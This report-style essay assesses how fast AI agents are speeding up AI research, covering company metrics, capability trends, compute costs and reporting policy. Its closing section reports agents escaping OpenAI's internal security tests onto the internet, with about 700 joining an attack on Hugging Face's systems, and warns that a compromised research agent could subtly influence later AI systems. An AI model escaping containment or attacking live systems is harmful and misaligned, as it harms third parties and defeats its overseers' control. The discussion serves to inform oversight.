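With differences this large, the overall success rate can rise even if agents don't improve at anything. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and serving code, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from 10% of the tasks to 40%, overall success rises from 30% to 47%. OpenAI warns that part of its measured improvement may come from a change in the mix of tasks. Its September report makes this more plausible, because technical help and monitoring, the two uses agents are best at, were among those that had grown most since January.

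The shift could also hide progress. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks that still fall in the same time range, and the success rate would then understate the gain. OpenAI could remove much of the problem by reporting what the October rate would have been with March's mix of tasks. Running the March and October models on the same stored tasks would be a better check.

In August, the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025, and it rose along with use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But OpenAI's compute also grew significantly over that period, and people with more chips can run more experiments without any help from AI. Agents do seem to have removed some obstacles. Researchers post fewer questions in one of the main support channels, and one team stopped holding troubleshooting office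 hours because so few people came. That saves time, but we can't tell from this whether the experiments became more informative.

### Code and decisions at Anthropic

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Together, these figures suggest that Claude wrote about 6.4 times as much code per engineer as the typical engineer merged in 2024, so most of Claude's code must be code that nobody would otherwise have written.

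Some of this extra code is clearly useful. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to it for that long, so it didn't gain four years of research. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR's first trial gives a stronger reason not to treat code volume as productivity, since developers in the trial wrote more code per task with AI but took longer to finish.

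Anthropic also tested whether Claude makes good research decisions. It searched real sessions from January to March 2026 for moments when a researcher took what turned out to be a detour. It then showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the human's or the model's next step was better. Across 129 moments, the judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's step better than the human's 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's step better 64% of the time.

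This comparison can measure progress between models, but it can't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong. In 127 other cases where the human's choice was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten were a detour, Mythos Preview would beat the human about 24% of the time overall. It would win more than half the time only if about two thirds of all decisions were detours. Claude could still be useful as a second opinion if researchers could tell when to follow its advice, but Anthropic didn't test whether they can.

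A fixed test avoids the problem of a changing task mix. Anthropic gives every new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. But the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and production code has usually been tuned far more. Fixed tests also stop being informative once models do nearly as well as possible. Benzinga (2026) reports that by August Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests had begun to reach that point.

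### What researchers would trade for agents

OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its compute. These answers are more useful than an ordinary productivity estimate because they express the value of agents in headcount and compute, the two inputs that growth models use.

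The headcount answer implies a productivity gain. If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.67 times as productive (1/0.6). This is close to Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 for Anthropic in the spring, and far below the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff estimated.

Interpreting the compute answer requires the Cobb–Douglas formula. If the compute elasticity, ε, is two thirds, being willing to give up 30% of compute implies that agents make labour about twice as productive. The two answers agree if ε is about 0.59, which happens to be the compute share that Ho and Whitfill calculated from OpenAI's 2024 budget before they adjusted it. At that value, agents raise total research effort by about 23%.

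The agreement could easily be luck. The question was hypothetical, staff had never made such a trade, the two medians may reflect different people's views, and a team can probably cope with less compute more easily for three months than for three years. But the questions take almost no effort to ask. If a company repeated them with each new model, and sometimes carried out the trade, it could estimate how quickly the value of agents is rising.

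### Acceleration in the models

If AI is speeding up research, model capabilities should eventually improve faster. Analysts look for this by fitting a straight line and a line that can bend to the best scores over time, then checking whether the bend improves the fit by more than chance would explain. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October.

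The timing suggests that something other than automated research caused both changes. They roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, at a time when AI agents could do little research. Epoch AI cautions that its measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so other abilities may not have accelerated as much.

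More recent changes are harder to detect. According to iXBT, OpenAI reports that its frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the ECI, while Epoch AI estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is 17% higher, but the two figures use different versions of the index and cover different periods and companies.

Even on the same index, confirming a 17% acceleration would take a long time. The next table assumes that the old trend is exactly 14 points a year, a new frontier model appears every three months, and scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. That scatter is realistic, since Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4.

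| New growth rate relative to the old | Extra points a year | Time needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.17-fold | 2.4 | 18 months |
| 1.5-fold | 7 | 9 months |
| 2-fold | 14 | 6 months |

These times are optimistic because an analyst seldom knows exactly what the old trend was or when it changed. The method can also give false positives, as Ho and colleagues found in their simulated histories.

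METR found a larger acceleration at Anthropic. On Anthropic's version of the index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's earlier estimate was about 1.7 times, and data on unreleased models raised it to 1.9. The same data made it much less plausible that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and then continued at the old pace. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only public models could reasonably argue for that explanation.

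METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Experimental compute, staff, data and AI remain possible causes. METR had access to figures on several of these when it attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the public version, so readers can't check how METR separated the causes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) lists two further reasons METR gave for caution: the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

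A capability index therefore gives a late signal, even to people inside a company. A model's score reflects research that people and agents did months earlier, before or during its training. The public must also wait until the company releases the model and someone tests it. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. METR later concluded that the report had understated the acceleration, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

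### Time horizons and other early signals

Time horizons are even noisier. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). At the recent rate of doubling every 131 days, that range covers about 16 months of progress. Whether a model is above the trend can also depend on the success rate used. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend at a 50% success rate, but on it or slightly below at 80%.

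Company data give much shorter time horizons than benchmarks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at just under half of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, while METR's central estimate of the horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released months earlier, was 71 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success also grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts had implied.

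The first point seems right, but the evidence on growth is less clear. In October, agents' success rate was 11 percentage points lower on tasks that were twice as long. If it fell by another 11 points at the next doubling in length, agents would complete 24% of tasks that take 8 to 16 hours, about the same as their success rate on 2-to-4-hour tasks in March. Task length at equal success would then have quadrupled in seven months, doubling every three and a half months. That is slightly faster than METR's trend, although the changing task mix could explain part of it.

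In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely pieces of text. Developers can measure perplexity before fine-tuning a model, which makes it an earlier signal. It also changes smoothly and doesn't depend on finding harder and harder tasks.

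The main objection is that perplexity leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and reasoning. Scores also depend on the test text and on how a model splits text into pieces, so comparing companies would require common rules for both. Perplexity could help reveal an acceleration in pretraining, but it would miss one from reinforcement learning.

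### Measures that companies could share

RAND researchers found in October 2026 that companies don't systematically report how much of their research they have automated. They also don't report how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much AI-generated ideas contribute to model improvements. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) concludes that it is therefore unclear how much AI is speeding up research. OpenAI's November report filled some of these gaps for its own research, but other developers would have to use the same definitions for companies to be compared.

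Epoch AI offers one possible standard, which divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The phases contain more than 60 tasks, according to *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by this scheme and found that output grew in every phase between January and August, though high-level planning was still a very small share.

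The volume of an agent's output is a poor measure of automation. Writing a program takes far more text than choosing which program to write, so planning would remain a small fraction of the output even if agents did all of it. Companies could learn more by recording who made the final decision on each task and how often people overruled the agent. They could also record how researchers spend the time that agents save them. If researchers move to work that AI can't do, that work is probably becoming the bottleneck.

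Cunningham and colleagues ask for three kinds of data that bear directly on the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

- The growth of algorithmic efficiency inside companies would help determine the returns to research.
- The division of research spending between people, data, experimental compute and inference would help show how strongly each input affects research effort.
- Direct measures of AI's contribution, such as its share of technical advances, would show whether agents are producing improvements or mainly carrying out people's ideas.

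OpenAI has taken a first step on the third by asking researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with every main idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring again credited people, but some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One said that Codex had contributed key insights. Another's idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

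A simple share of ideas credited to AI would be hard to interpret. In that last case, both the researcher and Codex were necessary, so any division of the credit would be arbitrary. A simple count would also give a breakthrough and a small adjustment equal weight. A company could instead log who proposed each change and who made it work, then retrain a model without the change to measure the change's compute-equivalent gain. Over several generations, the company could use the log to tell whether AI's contributions were becoming larger or only more numerous.

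OpenAI argues that governments should require AI companies to track and report their progress toward recursive self-improvement. A fixed set of measures would make it harder for companies to choose the ones that suit them best.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait could become a natural experiment, in which an event or policy changes one input at a known time and researchers measure the effect. Anthropic's researchers would keep using an older model during the wait, and comparing their work before and after the switch could show how much the newer model adds, which is the quantity missing from the condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

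The effect would be far too small to see in capability scores. If a new model makes research 10% faster, researchers who use the old one for 14 days lose about 1.3 days of progress. Even at 28 ECI points a year, that is only 0.1 points. Anthropic would have to measure the research itself, for example how long projects take and how much compute the resulting changes save.

A simple comparison of the two periods could still exaggerate the new model's benefit, because researchers know a better model is coming and may save their hardest tasks for it. Output would then dip during the wait and jump afterwards. To detect this, Anthropic would need a list of planned tasks made before the wait began, with a time estimate for each. It would also need to know whether anyone had already used unfinished versions of the new model during training.

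Researchers can also redirect compute, as OpenAI found in August 2026. When new security rules restricted work on its Astra model, the compute allocated to experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. Experiments with other models made up for about 85% of that drop, so the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI restricted experiments on the model, whereas Anthropic's rule concerns using a model to do research. But the same thing could happen at Anthropic if, while they wait, staff work on projects for which the older model is good enough. Anthropic would therefore have to record what people worked on, how much compute they used and how much they finished.

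The fixed wait is also a problem because, if every team switches on day 15, the model's effect is hard to separate from the effect of anything else that changes around then, such as a release deadline or a delivery of new chips. Safety teams could serve as a comparison group if the rule lets them use the model immediately, though their work differs from capabilities research. A better design would keep the 14-day minimum and give each capabilities team access on a random day in the following two weeks. Teams would wait an extra week on average, and Anthropic could compare teams with and without the new model on the same days.

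One such comparison would provide little evidence about a feedback loop, because a single model might be an unusually large or small improvement. Anthropic would have to repeat the comparison for several generations and record each model's capability on the same scale. It could then estimate how much each point of capability adds to research effort, and whether that gain is growing.

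## What the experiments cost and who has the compute to run them

Anthropic could compare two of its models during the 14-day wait at little extra cost, because it already has the researchers, the chips and the logs. Outsiders have to rent chips, and rental prices rose sharply in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists an H100 at $2.82 an hour in January. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports a 35% rise since then, which would bring the price to about $3.80. The cloud company Nebius has charged $4.50 since the start of October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The estimates below use $4 an hour. Customers with long contracts pay less, and companies that own their chips probably pay even less.

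### From $160 to $3.7 billion

The table gives the cost of GPU time for each kind of study. The retraining runs come from *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data from different sources. The trial with research teams is hypothetical.

| Study | GPU-hours | Cost at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One *TasteVal* run on a single GPU | 40 | $160 |
| Fable 5's longest speedrun attempt | 8 × 24 × 8.7 ≈ 1,670 | $6,700 |
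| One InnovationEval project by an agent | 3,000 | $12,000 |
| All the training runs for *LinMix* | 51,000 | $204,000 |
| Randomised trial with 26 research teams | 4.0 million | $16 million |
| One training run of 10^26 FLOP | 94 million | $375 million |
| One training run of 10^27 FLOP | 940 million | $3.7 billion |

Speedruns are popular with outsiders because checking an idea costs little. A training run of 86 seconds on eight GPUs uses 0.19 GPU-hours, or 76 cents, so 40 repeats cost about $30. Fable 5's attempt was expensive because it tried ideas for more than a week. It also used H200s, and at Nebius's new price for them the attempt would cost about $9,000.

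In the *LinMix* project, ten training runs of 4-billion-parameter models took 17,000 GPU-hours, while more than 7,000 runs of models with at most 100 million parameters took only 6,600. The experiments in the paper used 34,000 GPU-hours in total. Preliminary work and failed jobs used roughly another 17,000, about a third of the project's total compute.

In open-ended research, expert time can cost more than compute. The agents in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues used hundreds of GPU-hours, which would cost a few thousand dollars at most. But experts on each question had to spend days grading the results, so the team could study only two papers.

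By the earlier estimate, a team trial with 13 teams per group could distinguish a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 1 if one group had a tenth of the usual compute. Suppose each team has five researchers who each work 1,000 hours over six months at $150 an hour. Their pay comes to 26 × 5 × 1,000 × $150, or $19.5 million. If the usual allowance is 64 GPUs per team, the fully equipped teams use 13 × 64 × 4,380 GPU-hours, or about 3.6 million, and the others use a tenth of that. Pay and compute together cost about $36 million. An outsider would have to pay all of it, but a company already employs the teams and could use the spare chips for other projects.

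Studies of large groups of agents are also expensive. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites an outside estimate for the run in which about ten thousand OpenAI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours. By that estimate, the run would have cost a customer several million to about ten million dollars at list prices, while OpenAI's own computing cost may have been about one million. Measuring how progress depends on the number of agents would require repeating such a run with groups of several sizes, which an AI company could do with its own models for a fraction of what an outsider would pay.

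### Why the most decisive test is the least available

Because the value of an innovation can change with scale, the only direct way to find out whether it works at frontier scale is to train a frontier-sized model with it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a formula that gives the cost of such a run:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

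An H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The table's figures are calculated on the assumption that training achieves 30% of that, towards the top of the 15–35% range that Denain and Wu use for pretraining. The two largest sizes, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, are only round figures for the frontier.

Testing an innovation at frontier scale takes two training runs, one with the innovation and one without. A company that is training a new flagship model anyway can use that as one of the runs, but the other would cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more and produce a model the company doesn't need. Companies also usually make many changes at once in a new model, so they can't tell from the flagship alone how much each change contributed. Even companies with enough compute for a frontier-scale test therefore have little reason to run one.

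Researchers usually run a scaling ladder instead, a series of runs of increasing size from which they extrapolate to the frontier. The next table applies the same formula to several sizes. It also shows how long each run would take on all of Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer with 5,448 GH200 chips, if each chip did as much work as an H100.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of one run | Time on all of Isambard-AI |
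|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | $37 | 6 seconds |
| 10^22 | $37,000 | 1.7 hours |
| 10^24 | $3.7 million | 7 days |
| 10^26 | $375 million | 2 years |
| 10^27 | $3.7 billion | 20 years |

If each rung uses ten times as much compute as the one below, the lower rungs add only about 11% to the cost of the top one, so the important choice is how high to go. Lourie and colleagues found their extrapolations reliable over about one order of magnitude in model size, or about two in compute, since training data usually grows with the model. By that standard, a ladder aimed at 10^26 FLOP would have to reach 10^24, where a pair of runs costs about $7.5 million. A ladder aimed at 10^27 would have to reach 10^25, where a pair would cost about $75 million.

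These figures are optimistic, because even for small models, accurate predictions required testing 256 combinations of settings at each size. That much tuning costs about $9,600 at 10^19 FLOP per run, but $9.6 million at 10^22. Researchers would have to tune thoroughly on the smaller models and assume that the best settings change predictably with size.

A ladder can also lead researchers to discard good ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse and large ones better. Researchers who required an algorithm to win on every rung would drop these before testing them on large models.

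Still, outsiders could test much larger models than they usually do. The main retraining studies described earlier compared models trained with around 10^18 or 10^19 FLOP, where a single run costs a few dollars or tens of dollars. A well-funded academic project could afford to repeat the most important comparisons at 10^22 FLOP, as long as it didn't need to test hundreds of settings.

### How developers divide their compute

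Developers spend most of their research and development compute on work other than the final training of released models. Denain and Wu estimated the split for OpenAI and for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, that disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the split for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The dollar figures for Olmo 3 use the $4 price.

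| Developer | R&D compute | Share used for final runs | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Olmo 3 | $33 million (8.34 million GPU-hours) | 17.8% | $27 million |

At OpenAI, "everything else" includes synthetic data and models the company never released, as well as experiments. The company figures measure spending rather than computation, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, whose compute Denain and Wu had to guess within a tenfold range.

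Estimates of how strongly compute limits research depend on how much of a company's compute spending goes to experiments, which outsiders can't see. Ho and Whitfill's lower figure for compute's share of OpenAI's research spending, 59%, counts only $1 billion of research compute. If all $4.5 billion counted as experimental compute, the share would be about 87%, and their formula would put the returns to research with compute fixed at about 0.12 instead of 0.32. The 0.12 estimate is too low if much of the money went on things other than experiments.

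Records are much better for open models. Morrison and colleagues report that development used 68.5% of the compute for Olmo 3's pretraining, more than 91% for each later stage, and 97.5% for the stage that included experiments with data mixtures. An earlier study of a simpler series of models put development at about half of the total. The figure people usually quote for a model leaves out development. The *Olmo 3* (2025) technical report gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose well-known cost of $5.576 million comes from converting GPU-hours into dollars at market rates.

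Much of the development compute goes to a few large experiments. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) analysed the development of the speech model Moshi, which included 1,472 failed runs and 80 ablation runs (which remove or change one component). The failed runs used about a tenth of the development compute in total, and so did the ablations. Only four of the failed runs took more than a GPU-year, or about $35,000 at $4 per GPU-hour, compared with 13 of the ablations. Retraining studies consist mostly of ablations, so outsiders who run them have to pay for the more expensive kind of run.

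### Who has the chips

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That is about $137 million a day, although much of it must go to serving customers. The whole team trial, including pay, would cost as much as six hours of this compute. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

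The top AI developers together, including the laboratories within Google and Meta, probably used less than half of operational AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which estimates OpenAI's share at 10–15%. Outsiders' main problem is therefore getting a large block of chips at a price they can afford. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, so even outsiders who could pay couldn't always rent them.

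Academic researchers mostly rely on shared machines. Gundlach's team trained its small models on MIT's SuperCloud and at the Lincoln Laboratory Supercomputing Center. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource pilot has given researchers time on government computers and donated commercial services since 2024. For a much larger project, the Olmo 3 team used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, to generate training data. Using all of Isambard-AI, the entire *LinMix* project would take less than ten hours, and two training runs like the one for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter base model would take 17 days. But hundreds of groups in other sciences also want these machines, and few allocation committees would give one project the whole computer for weeks.

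### How access shapes the findings

Outside researchers study what they can afford and what companies let them see, which means small models, public contests and finished products. Their results are therefore strongest on cheap, measurable tasks and weakest on large experiments, unpublished methods and the daily work of research teams. Their studies could miss acceleration that happens only in work they can't observe. They could also overstate acceleration, because agents do best on the quickly checked tasks that outsiders can afford to test.

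Companies have the missing data, but they decide what to measure and publish. Evidence of fast self-improvement could attract investors and support the case for regulation that suits the leading companies, while evidence of slow progress could reassure governments. Because a company could benefit from either result, readers can't correct its figures just by adjusting them up or down. They need to know what the company measured and what it left out, such as the evidence that Anthropic withheld from METR's public findings.

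Developers also control which models outsiders can test. Anthropic's limits on Fable 5, which kept it out of the shadow evaluations, may be a sensible safety measure, but they leave independent evidence one model generation behind. Money also matters more when agents do the research. Gusev and Bernal Neira ask whether the best researcher will become the one with the largest computing budget. If so, the gap in access will affect the quality of outside research as well as the size of the models it covers.

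Outside researchers have their own interests and funders. Gundlach's team, for example, received money from Microsoft and philanthropic foundations. But when outsiders publish their code and data, others can check their results, which is harder when the evidence is confidential.

### Ways to narrow the gap

Developers of open models run large experiments that outsiders can't, and they keep records of the ones that fail. They also have fewer secrets to protect than developers of closed models. If the Olmo team published how much compute each of its development runs used and how much the run improved the models, researchers could estimate how much compute an improvement takes at a scale far above the speedrun's. The main limitation is that these developers borrow many ideas from elsewhere, so the compute they use themselves understates the effort behind each gain.

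Sharing one training run among several experiments can also lower costs. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) retrained an open 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, with ten experiments built into the training data. By the formula above, that takes about $7,000 of compute, instead of $70,000 for ten separate runs. This works when each experiment changes a small part of the data and the changes don't interfere. It can't be used to compare ten optimisers, because each optimiser needs its own run.

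Partnerships between companies and outsiders are the most practical way to get frontier evidence. The company would supply the compute and data, and the outsiders would choose the comparison and analyse the results. Both sides would have to agree before the experiment on what to publish, or the company could withhold an unwelcome result. A tenth of one percent of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget would be about $50 million, more than the whole team trial would cost.

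Required reporting would cost less and could cover every major developer. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong, under securities rules unrelated to AI safety, which shows that required reporting can work. Denain and Wu expect similar evidence if OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic go public. But accounts written for investors don't separate spending on experiments from spending on synthetic data, or human-led experiments from AI-directed ones. Both are among the gaps that Sarma and colleagues found. Developers would need to use common definitions, and someone would need the authority to check their reports.

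Evaluators inside the companies could do that checking. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators there, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, or several generations of models at the current pace. Evaluators could verify a company's logs and analysis without making them public. But to determine whether an innovation works at frontier scale, they would also need the power to request experiments and some compute to run them on.

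Waiting for prices to fall is unlikely to make experiments at the frontier affordable. SemiAnalysis' H100 price index fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.82 in January 2026, about a third a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At those rates, a test that uses as much compute as the largest models becomes about 2.8 times as expensive each year, without counting the price rises of 2026. Falling prices do make tests of a fixed size cheaper, including repeats of experiments that only companies could once afford.

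### The case against wider access

Frontier-scale experiments might reveal too little to justify the compute they use. An extra run at 10^26 FLOP would use as much compute as ten of the hypothetical team trials, and might show only that one innovation worked in one model. A company could reasonably prefer to use that compute for safety research or to serve customers. This objection is much weaker for surveys, reports and access to existing logs, which need almost no compute.

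Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. Denain and Wu point out that if about 90% of a company's R&D compute goes to finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can avoid much of that spending. Publishing which innovations succeed at frontier scale would give away the most expensive part of the research, and could also speed up AI progress, including at companies that take fewer precautions. But estimating the returns to research doesn't require publishing details of the innovations. A company could publish the compute its improvements saved and the labour and compute it spent finding them, and let an auditor check the details.

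Some experiments would advance AI research by succeeding. If a study builds a better self-improving agent, that agent still exists after the study ends, and a good test of research ability can become a training task. For small models the added risk seems low, since companies already run far larger experiments of the same kind. The risk grows when an experiment uses frontier models, lets them improve themselves over many rounds, or gives them a lot of compute.

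Large groups of agents can also cause direct harm. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe an incident in July 2026 in which agents escaped from OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests onto the internet, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face's live systems. Research agents inside companies pose a further danger because they can access the most sensitive code, data and models. Sarma and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromised such an agent could subtly influence later AI systems. Few universities could contain thousands of capable agents or protect a frontier model's weights. For the riskiest experiments, it would be safer to bring a few independent researchers into a secure company laboratory than to send the models and methods to them.
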